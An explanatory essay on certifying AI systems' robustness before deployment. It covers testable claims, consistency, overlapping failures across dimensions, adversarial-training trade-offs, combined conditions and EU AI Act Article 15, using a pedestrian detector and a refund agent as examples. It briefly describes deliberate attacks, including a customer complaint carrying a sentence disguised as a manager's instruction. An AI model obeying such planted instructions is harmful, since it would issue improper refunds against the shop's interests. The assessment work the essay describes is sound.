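# Certifying AI systems before deployment on several dimensions of robustness

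## What a certificate claims and what robustness means

A certificate for an AI system is an assessor's formal statement that a specific system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. In pre-deployment certification, the assessor issues it before the system starts work with real users. The buyers and regulators who rely on it can seldom repeat the tests themselves. Older safety-critical industries have long used similar arrangements. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) traces aerospace audits of how an aircraft's parts work together back to the 1960s.

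Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change, and it is hard to certify. A system may score well on its developers' test data but do worse once a camera lens gets dirty or a supplier reorganises a database. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) therefore consider good performance under ordinary test conditions insufficient in fields such as healthcare and transport. They add that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. Assessors therefore measure robustness along several dimensions, one for each type of change, and must then reach a single decision from the separate results.

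Two imaginary systems serve as examples. One is an image classifier that labels each picture from a car's camera as containing a pedestrian or not. The other is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps. It answers a shop's customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The figures for both are illustrative.

### Tests, evaluations, audits and certificates

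Suppose the pedestrian detector has to find at least 95% of pedestrians in fog. In a test, engineers run it on 5,000 foggy pictures that each contain a pedestrian and record the output for every picture. In an evaluation, they turn those records into a score, here 4,800 hits out of 5,000, or 96%. In an audit, somebody judges whether the score supports the claim. The auditor checks whether the engineers photographed real fog or added grey haze with software, whether the developers had already trained the detector on these pictures, and whether the tested version is the one that will go into the car. If the answer to any of these is bad, the auditor can reject the score even though it is above 95%. Finally, a certificate records the judgement in a formal statement.

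The official vocabulary follows roughly the same sequence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. An audit means gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to see how far the object fulfils the requirements. Somebody must define those requirements before the audit starts, which rules out choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. A decision follows, and then "attestation", which means issuing the statement. ISO/IEC reserves the word "certification" for attestation by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A provider that attests to its own product makes a "declaration", even if it hires a consultant who works under its control.

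Writers on AI are less consistent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies "evaluation" to any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, so the word covers both testing and scoring. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" for a combined check of process and technology, because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. Aerospace audits, as Davis and colleagues describe them, require independent external auditors, a traceable process under a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks such conditions, including independence. A buyer therefore learns little from the word "audited" without knowing who audited what, and against which standard.

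The refund agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Tests of the model alone cannot show whether the agent pays a customer twice when the payment tool responds late. Yet Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

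Readers can easily overestimate what a certificate guarantees. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity conveys assurance that the object has met the requirements, but it is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes audits guarantee and the narrower job auditors have.

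Certifying a system's robustness is easily confused with "certified robustness", a technical term in machine learning. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), which surveys the field's terms, explains it as a guarantee that a classification stays stable for any input within a certain range. For the pedestrian detector, this might be a proof that no change to the pixels below a set size can alter the label. An assessor can use such a proof as evidence, but it covers only small pixel changes and doesn't show how well the detector would work in another city.

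### Robustness of what, and to what

A robustness claim can be tested only if it specifies both "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining robustness in these terms because it finds more general definitions too abstract to use. One such definition, which it takes from an ISO/IEC technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as maintaining a level of performance under any circumstances. No finite set of tests can cover "any circumstances", and every camera fails in thick enough fog.

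The "of what" is the part of the system's performance that has to stay stable. For a classifier, this is often recall, the share of real cases it finds, or precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct. The choice depends on which error does more harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, where a positive answer means "harmless". High precision matters most there because blocking some acceptable videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may put recall first and accept false alerts.

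For the pedestrian detector, the requirement should cover recall but also limit false alarms. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020), which also uses pedestrian detection as its example, treats robustness as recall in the presence of perturbation (a defined change to the input). But a detector that labels every picture "pedestrian" has 100% recall in any weather, and it would be useless in a car because the car would brake on every empty street.

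The "to what" is the change that the system has to withstand, and it can differ sharply between similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies in which neural networks of the same general type classify images. In one, the network looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and the researchers subjected it to six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, the network looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams used the same measure of how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, and compared its value before and after the change. But they tested different changes, so even if the kidney cancer network resisted the attacks, a hospital could not infer from that how it would perform on a different patient population.

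The relation also needs an operating domain, a tolerated loss and a severity of change. The operating domain is the range of uses and conditions for which the system is to be certified, such as daytime driving in cities. The tolerated loss is how far performance may fall under the change before the system counts as failing, measured from a baseline under standard conditions. Tamponi and colleagues would allow less loss where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions. Severity matters because *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) frames the robustness question as whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly, and a test at one severity cannot show which. For example, a detector may find 96% of pedestrians at 150 metres of visibility and 60% at 100.

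### The main kinds of change

Natural corruption is unintended damage to the input, such as blur, sensor noise or fog. Shifted data come from a different population than the training data, for example street scenes from a country where people dress differently. Rephrased requests keep the meaning of a user's message but change the wording ("I want my money back" instead of "please process a refund"). When tools or data formats change, every component still works, but what it expects or returns is different, for example because a database field has a new name. Component faults are breakdowns, such as a tool timing out, returning an error or delivering half an answer. In a deliberate attack, someone designs the input to make the system misbehave, for example by including in a complaint a sentence that looks like an instruction from the shop's manager.

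Researchers commonly divide robustness into natural robustness, which concerns spontaneous changes such as fog, and adversarial robustness, which concerns attacks. The distinction matters to an assessor because attackers search for a system's weak spots, so a success rate under attack depends on how much skill and effort the testers put into attacking.

### From "the system is robust" to a testable claim

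A robustness claim is a testable statement that names the system, the behaviour to be kept, the conditions and the pass mark, the result that the system has to reach. Owotogbe and colleagues illustrate the form with an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity affects the pictures. For the two running examples, a claim about one kind of change might look like this:

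| Part of the claim | Pedestrian detector | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Classifier version 3.2, with its camera and image processing | Model, scaffold, instructions and tools, each with its version number |
| Operating domain | City streets by day, up to 50 km/h | Refund requests in English, for orders under €500 |
| Behaviour to be kept | Labels pictures with a pedestrian as such, and other pictures as empty | Pays the right amount once where shop policy allows it; otherwise refuses or hands over to staff |
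| Change | Fog, with visibility of 100 to 200 metres | The order database returns dates as month/day instead of day/month |
| Pass mark | Recall of at least 95%; false alarms on at most 5% of empty pictures | Correct outcome in at least 95% of requests; a wrongful refund in at most 0.5% |

If the detector's recall in clear weather is 98%, its pass mark in fog allows a loss of three percentage points. A claim that limited only the loss would also pass a detector whose recall falls from 70% to 69%, which is stable but dangerous. Setting a minimum result under the changed conditions avoids this, and the assessor can still report the size of the drop alongside it.

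The change of date format in the agent's column can lead to a wrong refund even when nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the system. Suppose a customer bought a coat on 4 March and asks for a refund on 20 April, at a shop that allows thirty days. The agent should refuse, because the purchase was 47 days ago. The database used to return the order date as "04/03", but under the new format it returns "03/04". An agent that still reads the day first takes this for 3 April, counts 17 days and pays the refund.

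A component fault would need a separate claim, because the acceptable behaviour is different. When the order database is down, the agent cannot know whether a refund is due, so it cannot be required to pay correctly. It should instead pay nothing and pass the customer to a member of staff. Testers also have to change what they measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent over its trajectory, the full series of steps it takes, because its reliability depends on how it acts throughout the task. For example, an agent whose payment call times out may try again and pay the customer twice, then send a message that is correct.

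### Consistency

Assessors often test robustness alongside consistency, a related property measured without changing the input. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes consistency as whether running the same task several times leads to the same outcome by a similar route. Conventional classifiers normally give the same picture the same label, but agents built on language models can vary from run to run.

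An average success rate does not show this variation. Suppose one refund agent handles each request correctly with 90% probability, independently on each run, while another always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%. Both average 90%. If each request is run five times, the first agent gets all five runs right for only about 59% of requests (0.9 to the fifth power), while the second does so for 90%. The second agent's failures are also easier to deal with, because its developers can look for what the failing requests have in common, then repair the fault or exclude such requests from the operating domain.

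Consistency also affects how one reads a robustness test. Suppose testers take 100 requests that the erratic agent has just handled correctly, rephrase them and see ten failures. The agent would fail on about ten of the 100 even if the testers repeated them word for word, so the result is no evidence that it is sensitive to wording. To tell whether the failures come from the new wording or from the agent's inconsistency, the testers have to run the original requests repeatedly as well.

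### What a single score hides

Suppose an assessor runs the refund agent on 1,000 requests, 200 under each of five conditions. It succeeds on 99% of ordinary requests, 97% of rephrased ones, 96% with changed data formats, 95% with tool faults and 63% under deliberate attack. The average is 90%. An agent that succeeds on 90% under every condition has the same average, but it fails on 20 of the 200 requests under attack, while the first agent fails on 74. The average also depends on the mix of tests. If attacks make up 5% of the requests instead of 20%, with the rest spread evenly, the first agent's average rises to about 95% without any change to the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that deployment decisions vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and other choices in the test set-up.

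A misleading average may move a system down a few places in a research ranking, but deployment is a yes or no decision. With a pass mark of 90% on the average, this agent passes without qualification. If the shop also required 90% under attack, this would be a false certification, meaning that the assessor has certified a system that misses at least one requirement. The average also won't predict the shop's losses, because fraudsters choose their own method and will repeat whichever one works. To catch this before release, the assessor has to keep the results as a robustness profile, a list with a separate entry for every dimension, so that whoever makes the decision can see the 63%.

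## How one kind of robustness relates to another

An assessor who records each dimension of robustness separately assumes that a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. People often call the dimensions "independent", but the word can mean at least three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

### Three meanings of independence

Two dimensions of robustness can be independent in concept, meaning that a tester can define and apply one change without the other. Fog and a renamed database field are independent in this way, as are rephrased requests and tool faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) calls consistency, robustness to rewording and tolerance of faults "orthogonal" dimensions of an agent's reliability, but adds that they interact in complex ways. These statements are compatible because dimensions that are distinct in concept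 can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

Two kinds of robustness can also be related in how they rank agents. The agent that ranks first of ten at handling rephrased requests may rank eighth at handling tool faults. If rankings always agreed, a buyer could choose between products after testing a single dimension, and an assessor could treat a published result on one dimension as evidence about the others.

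The third meaning is the statistical one, and it concerns failures on particular tasks. Two dimensions are independent in this sense if an agent's failure on a task under one change says nothing about whether it will fail the same task under the other. Suppose an agent fails on 3% of tasks on each of six dimensions, and the assessor has run the same 1,000 tasks under all six changes:

| How the failures fall | Tasks that fail on at least one dimension |
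|---|---|
| The same 30 tasks fail every time | 30 (3%) |
| Failures are independent | 167 (16.7%) |
| No task fails more than once | 180 (18%) |

The middle figure comes from the chance of passing all six, which is 0.97 to the sixth power, or 83.3%. It is close to the maximum because two rare failures seldom occur on the same task by chance.

All three cases produce the same robustness profile, with six entries of 97%, but developers would respond to them differently. If the same 30 tasks fail under every change, one repair or a slightly narrower operating domain may be enough. If 180 tasks each fail under one change, nearly a fifth of the operating domain is unsafe under some condition, and no simple exclusion will help. An assessor can tell these cases apart only by running the same tasks under every change and recording which ones fail.

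### Whether rankings carry over

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how ten language models, acting as agents, cope with flawed information. They changed one of four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. For each target, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or put in something wrong, which gave 12 families of changes. For the refund agent, deleting the thirty-day limit from the shop's policy would belong to one family, and misnaming a field in the payment tool's description would belong to another.

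A language model wrote the changes, and a second one checked that each change altered only its target, preserved the goal and left the task solvable. When information was missing, the agent could ask a simulated user for it. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, 25 from each. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications. Every model used the same scaffold and attempted each task once unchanged and once under each family of changes, which makes 300 changed runs per benchmark.

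All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. Individual models varied widely:

| Model | APEX-Agents, unchanged | Relative loss | Toolathlon, unchanged | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
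| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both score 64.0 on unchanged APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen's score falls almost three times as much when the information is flawed. The score on unchanged tasks alone gives no reason to prefer either model. Kimi-K3's score falls the least on that benchmark, but its score with flawed information is 39.0, well below Hunyuan's 54.1.

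The order of the models also changed between the benchmarks. When all ten are ranked by relative loss on each, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This compares two kinds of work rather than two kinds of change, but it suggests that a robustness result from legal and financial tasks may not hold for office software, even when testers make the same 12 kinds of change. In an analysis of five of the models, flawed procedures and redundant information did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while information missing from the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon.

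With so few tasks and models, these figures have wide margins of error. GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 unchanged Toolathlon tasks, and its relative loss is 55.6%. If it had solved three, with the same results on the changed tasks, its loss would have been about 41%. A correlation of 0.05 among ten models is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.6 to +0.65, so it cannot establish that the two rankings are unrelated. Xu and colleagues also included only those of the 79 Toolathlon tasks for which all runs finished within their computing budget.

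General capability was a poor substitute for measuring robustness directly. More capable models tended to lose less, but the association across the ten models was not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents.

In other comparisons, model rankings only sometimes carried over from one dimension to another. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks of different lengths, for 23,392 runs in all. The models ranked substantially differently on capability than on reliability, and some moved several places between medium and very long tasks. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) found more stable rankings when five models diagnosed simulated patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took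 the top two places both when patients invented symptoms and when they withheld information, though in reverse order. An assessor therefore has no way of knowing in advance whether a ranking will carry over.

### Whether failures coincide

Xu and colleagues also checked whether different changes lower scores on the same tasks. For 75 combinations of a model and a task, they calculated how far the score fell under each of the 12 families of changes. They then correlated these falls for every pair of families, controlling for the model and its result on the unchanged task. If failures were independent, the correlations would be near zero. The 66 estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.66, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 58 of them.

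Pairs of families that changed the same target had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for pairs that shared only the type of change and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither. The location of a flaw therefore seems to matter slightly more than its type, but this difference is small compared with the correlation between families that shared neither.

Some of the overlap may reflect task difficulty. Each model attempted each unchanged task only once, so a hard task can look easy because of one lucky success and then tend to fail under every change. The reason for the overlap doesn't affect the count of tasks that fail under at least one change.

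If a system fails 3% of tasks on each of two dimensions and the failures are independent, it fails 0.09% of tasks on both dimensions and 5.9% on at least one. If the failures have a correlation of 0.4, those figures become about 1.3% and 4.7%. Assuming independence would therefore moderately overestimate the number of tasks with at least one failure, but underestimate the number with two about fourteenfold. For six dimensions, a beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair gives about 8% of tasks with at least one failure, compared with 16.7% under independence. These figures are only illustrative, because Xu and colleagues correlated falls in score rather than passes and failures.

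One likely cause of the overlap is that agents do not check what they read, which exposes them to wrong procedures, wrong context and wrong tool descriptions alike. Xu and colleagues examined all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after solving the unchanged one. The agent never suspected that somebody had altered its information, and in 27 runs it never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13 runs, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward.

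In one case, the agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying another. The correct method subtracts the multiple paid for the target (4.5) from the buyer's own multiple (17.1), then multiplies by the target's earnings of $466 million, which gives about $5,872 million. The testers had deleted the buyer's multiple from the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent neither searched the deck for it nor asked. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the purchase rather than the gain. Xu and colleagues examined only this model, whose relative loss on APEX-Agents was the largest of the ten, so other agents may check more often.

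Failures can also differ within a single family of changes. When the testers rewrote a tool's description for Hunyuan-3-High, success fell by 21.1 percentage points, a net loss of four tasks out of 19. When they added a tool that did not exist, it fell by 4.3 points, a net loss of one task out of 23. A false description produces no error message, so the agent gets no hint that it has misunderstood the tool. These counts are too small to establish that the two changes differ in effect, but they do suggest that an assessor should not test only the most conspicuous change and treat the result as representative of a whole dimension.

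### Trade-offs in training

Improving one kind of robustness can weaken another. Researchers have studied such trade-offs mostly in image classifiers that undergo adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the classifier and train it to label them correctly. An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel slightly, an ℓ1 attack may concentrate its changes on a few pixels, and an ℓ2 attack falls between the two. Other attacks rotate or shift the whole picture.

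Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some kinds of robustness can exclude each other. In their model, a classifier chooses between two labels using one strong feature, which usually points to the right label, and many weak features, which are each only slightly informative but reliable when added together. A classifier that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to an attacker who can change every feature slightly, because such changes can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. Relying on the strong feature instead leaves the classifier vulnerable to an attacker who can change one feature a lot, which can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. For this task, no classifier can get its average error across the two attacks below 50%, the error rate of always giving the same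 answer.

Real pictures are more complicated, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, and there they found that one model could resist two kinds of attack, but less often than specialised models resisted one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a model trained only against slight changes to every pixel resisted them on 91.4% of pictures. Another, trained only against rotations and shifts, resisted those on 94.6%. A single model as good as both could have resisted both attacks on up to 91.4% of pictures, but their best joint model did so on 83.8%. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the upper limit for resisting both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was 66.2%, and the best joint model reached 61.1%.

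The same experiments give early evidence on whether different attacks succeed on the same pictures. The joint model for digits resisted the pixel attack on 89.6% of pictures, the rotations on 85.6% and both on 83.8%. Both attacks therefore succeeded on 8.6% of pictures, and exactly one succeeded on 7.6%. If failures had been independent, both would have succeeded on 1.5%. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that, for most pictures, their models resist either all the changes or none, perhaps because some pictures are inherently easier to classify. So dimensions can trade off against each other during training even when the finished model's failures overlap strongly.

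Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, reduced the cost. Earlier joint training built a separate attack of each type and trained the model on the strongest, or on all of them. Maini and colleagues instead built one attack step by step. At every step they worked out the most damaging next move under each of the three limits and took the worst. Their results for handwritten digits show both what specialised training misses and what joint training gains:

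| Model trained against | Resists ℓ∞ | Resists ℓ2 | Resists ℓ1 | Resists all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to every pixel (ℓ∞) | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Strong changes to a few pixels (ℓ1) | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| All three, by the new method | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

An assessor who tested the first model only against the attack it had trained on would report 90.3% and miss an almost complete failure against the other two. The jointly trained model is more balanced but scores nearly 28 percentage points lower on the first attack. Its failures also overlap heavily, since it resisted all three attacks on 58.4% of pictures, compared with the roughly 28% expected if failures were independent. However, all three attacks make small changes to pixels, so this overlap is a poor guide to how much failures would overlap between, say, fog and a picture from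 another country. On CIFAR10, the method raised resistance to all three attacks from 40.6% to 47.0%.

Later work has improved on such figures without removing the conflict. *S2O* (2026) adds a training term based on statistics of the model's weights, and claims the best joint resistance so far to the three pixel attacks on CIFAR10, at two settings of attack strength. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) briefly trains a model against each of 21 attacks in turn and measures the effect on robustness to each of the others. The gains and losses added up to a small net loss. Training against small pixel changes helped with most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural-looking corruptions, but training against most semantic attacks tended to weaken resistance to small pixel changes.

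Such papers define "union" robustness differently, so readers have to check the definition before comparing results. Maini and colleagues count an image only if the model resists every attack on it, and *S2O* uses the same definition. *Generalist++* (2025) instead averages the results against two attacks. The joint CIFAR10 model of Maini and colleagues resisted ℓ∞ attacks on 48.0% of images and ℓ2 attacks on 64.3%. It would therefore score 56% under the *Generalist++* definition, but at most 48% under the first definition.

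Because of trade-offs between kinds of robustness, a certifier can't rely on earlier test results after a developer repairs a system. If the pedestrian detector misses its pass mark in fog and the developers retrain it on foggy pictures, its earlier results against attacks no longer count as evidence. This matters most when a system must meet every pass mark at once, because a repair that raises one score may push another below its mark.

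### When two conditions occur together

Testing each condition separately can also miss failures that arise only when conditions coincide. Suppose customers of the shop normally mention when they bought an item. If the order database switches from day/month to month/day, the refund agent notices that the date it reads differs from the customer's and hands the case to staff. If a customer gives only an order number and the database works as usual, the agent reads the right date. When both happen, the agent misreads the date, has no other date to compare it with, and pays a refund that is not due. Either the usual date format or the customer's date would have prevented the error, so the two changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

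A system can fail more often under two conditions than under one even if the conditions don't interact. If each condition causes a different 5% of cases to fail, about 10% should fail when both occur. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) separates the possible explanations by comparing three quantities. The first is the product of the success rates under each condition, which predicts joint success if failures are independent. The second is the share of cases that succeed under every condition separately. The third is the share that succeed when all conditions apply at once. A gap between the first and second means that the separate failures overlap more or less than they would if they were independent. A gap between the second and third arises only from combining the conditions.

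In one illustration, a robot starts from six positions, and each of three changes makes it fail from a different one. Multiplying the three success rates gives (5/6)³, or 58%. The robot succeeds from three of the six positions (50%) under every change applied separately, but from only two (33%) when all three are applied together. The separate tests reveal the drop from 58% to 50% if someone keeps the results for each position, but they cannot reveal the further drop to 33%.

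Sawada and Kasahara tested six robot policies, models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. They changed the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor response and wording, one at a time and then all together, in 400 matched cases at each of three levels of severity. In the worst condition, 34.5% of cases had a different outcome from what the separate tests implied. Some cases passed every separate test but failed the combined one, while others failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These opposite changes could nearly cancel out, so that in one condition 29.0% of cases changed outcome with no detectable difference in the overall success rate.

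Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because several of the policies can behave differently from run to run. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the runs and found similar rates of reversal, but this alone does not rule out chance, since an erratic policy would also reverse outcomes at a steady rate.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another robot benchmark, reports a larger drop. Models that succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of trials under single changes succeeded in only 9.2% to 12.9% under certain combinations. Its developers warn that falling below the weakest single result does not by itself prove an interaction, since separate failures can add up. But added-up failures cannot explain the results for combinations of two changes. If each change spoils at most 30.4% of trials, two together spoil at most 60.8%, even if they never affect the same trial, so at least 39% should still succeed. For the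 combination of three changes, the same reasoning guarantees only about 9% success, so added-up failures could explain the result.

Luo and colleagues had five language models each diagnose 85 cases under 17 settings, six of which combined two kinds of bad behaviour by simulated patients. Average accuracy was 78.8% with cooperative patients, 81.2% when patients gave incoherent answers, and 56.5% when they invented symptoms. If the two effects were independent, accuracy with both behaviours should have been about 58% (56.5% × 81.2% / 78.8%), but it was 40.9%. An assessor who tested each behaviour separately would have concluded that incoherent answers were harmless.

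All three combinations with invented symptoms showed this pattern, with accuracy at 70% to 81% of the prediction. The other three were close to the prediction, at 97% to 109%. Luo and colleagues also counted the cases that a model diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and under each behaviour alone but got wrong under both together. The share was 35% to 44% for pairs with invented symptoms and 11% to 16% for the rest. The second range is a baseline for how often such reversals happen when the average shows no sign of an interaction. A language model played the patients, and the researchers tried only six pairs, with every behaviour at its most extreme level, so the finding that half the pairs interacted is weak evidence of how common interactions are in general.

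Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* aims to measure how agents that use tools perform under combinations of changed requests and tool failures. It defines a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), as the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k repeated runs when testers change the request with intensity ε and make tools fail with intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, for example, testers replace words with synonyms and reorder the user's conditions. At ε = 0.2, they also paraphrase and add irrelevant details. At λ = 0.2, roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls go wrong, for instance through timeouts or incomplete answers. A complete surface would show interactions between the settings, because it would have a value for every combination of them.

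The experiments cover 20 tasks from scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran each task twice in every combination of two models, two agent designs, three levels of rewording and two levels of tool faults, for 960 runs. Another 320 runs with particular types of fault bring the total to 1,280. The main result is that success with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original requests to 88.1% (141 of 160) at the strongest rewording. Both figures combine the runs with and without tool faults, so they show the effect of rewording alone.

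Testing for an interaction between rewording and faults requires four success rates: with neither change, with rewording only, with faults only and with both. Gupta reports 96.88% with neither and 84.0% with both, but doesn't give the full table. The 96.88% cannot be right for a single setting, because each setting had 80 runs and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives that percentage. Gupta's figures for the effect of faults also disagree. In one analysis, faults lowered success by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the agent's design, but a separate test with mixed faults still reached 96.25%. If rewording and faults had separate effects, the first finding would predict about 80% success under both, which is lower than the reported 84.0%. The second would predict about 87.5%, which exceeds the reported figure by roughly three runs out of 80.

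The published data therefore show separate effects but no demonstrable interaction. They come from two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with only two runs per setting, which is too few to measure consistency well. Agents scored 96.25% on the test with mixed faults, close to the 96.7% average of the tests with one fault type each. The mixed test spread a similar number of faults over several types, which is enough to explain why agents did better on it than with rate limits alone, where a tool refuses calls that come too fast. Gupta suggests instead that mixed faults partly cancel each other out.

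Attackers can combine changes on purpose. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker mix rotation with pixel noise, each weaker than in the separate tests. Their best joint model for digits withstood either attack at full strength on 83.8% of pictures, but the mixture on only 62.6%. On photographs, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered the figure much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The added effect of a combination therefore depends on which changes it combines, and testing each change separately does not reveal it.

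### How much independence an assessor can assume

The evidence supports treating the dimensions of robustness as conceptually distinct and testing each one separately, because a system can be strong on one and nearly helpless on another. In the agents and classifiers that researchers have checked task by task, however, failures on different dimensions overlap more than they would if the dimensions were statistically independent, though usually not enough for a test of one dimension to replace a test of another. Multiplying the success rates is therefore unsafe, because it tends to overstate how many tasks have a weakness on at least one dimension, understates how many have weaknesses on several, and can badly overestimate success when several of the tested conditions occur at once.

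If an assessor has tested different tasks under each change, the safe course is to add up the failure rates. The refund agent described earlier failed on 1%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 37% of requests under its five conditions, so anywhere from 37% to 50% of requests could fail under at least one of them. Running the same requests under all five conditions would let the assessor count those requests directly, without extra runs.

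Even that count would leave out interactions. Nobody can test every combination, since combinations multiply much faster than dimensions. A certifier can start with combinations that are likely to occur together, or in which one change removes the information that helps the system handle the other. For the refund agent, one test would pair the new date format with requests that give only an order number. Another would pair a payment tool that times out with a customer who repeats the request, because either event alone can lead the agent to pay twice.

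## What laws, standards and assessment schemes require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is making robustness a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act starts from ethical principles and makes some of them legally binding for these systems. The Act does not specify which dimensions of robustness to test, how to measure them or which result is good enough. Those choices fall to technical standards, which are late, and the most detailed draft on robustness testing leaves most of them to the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name.

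The requirements do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date for Annex III. The requirements were delayed, according to the amendment's preamble, because neither the standards nor the national arrangements for assessment were ready. A system on the market before the new dates has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

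### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 contains the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The paragraph numbers below follow the European Commission's online edition of the legal text, *Article 15*. Tamponi and colleagues cite the rule on errors and faults as 15.3 and the rule on systems that keep learning as 15.4, but both are in 15(4).

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Under Article 15(4), it must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers may use backup components and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Article 15(5) covers attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components, use inputs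 designed to cause a mistake, or try to extract confidential information.

Of the six kinds of change described earlier, component faults and deliberate attacks clearly fall under these rules. Fog and a new date format are arguably inconsistencies in the system's surroundings, and an oddly worded request arises from interaction with a person. Shifted data are harder to place because using a system on patients in another country, for example, is neither an error nor a fault. An assessor who wants a legal basis for testing on those patients has to rely on the general duty to perform consistently or on the word "appropriate".

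Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no robustness metric or pass mark. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act's requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" can't serve as a pass mark either, because it depends on what others have achieved. The provider of an agent that succeeds on 63% of requests under attack could argue that nobody knows how to do better.

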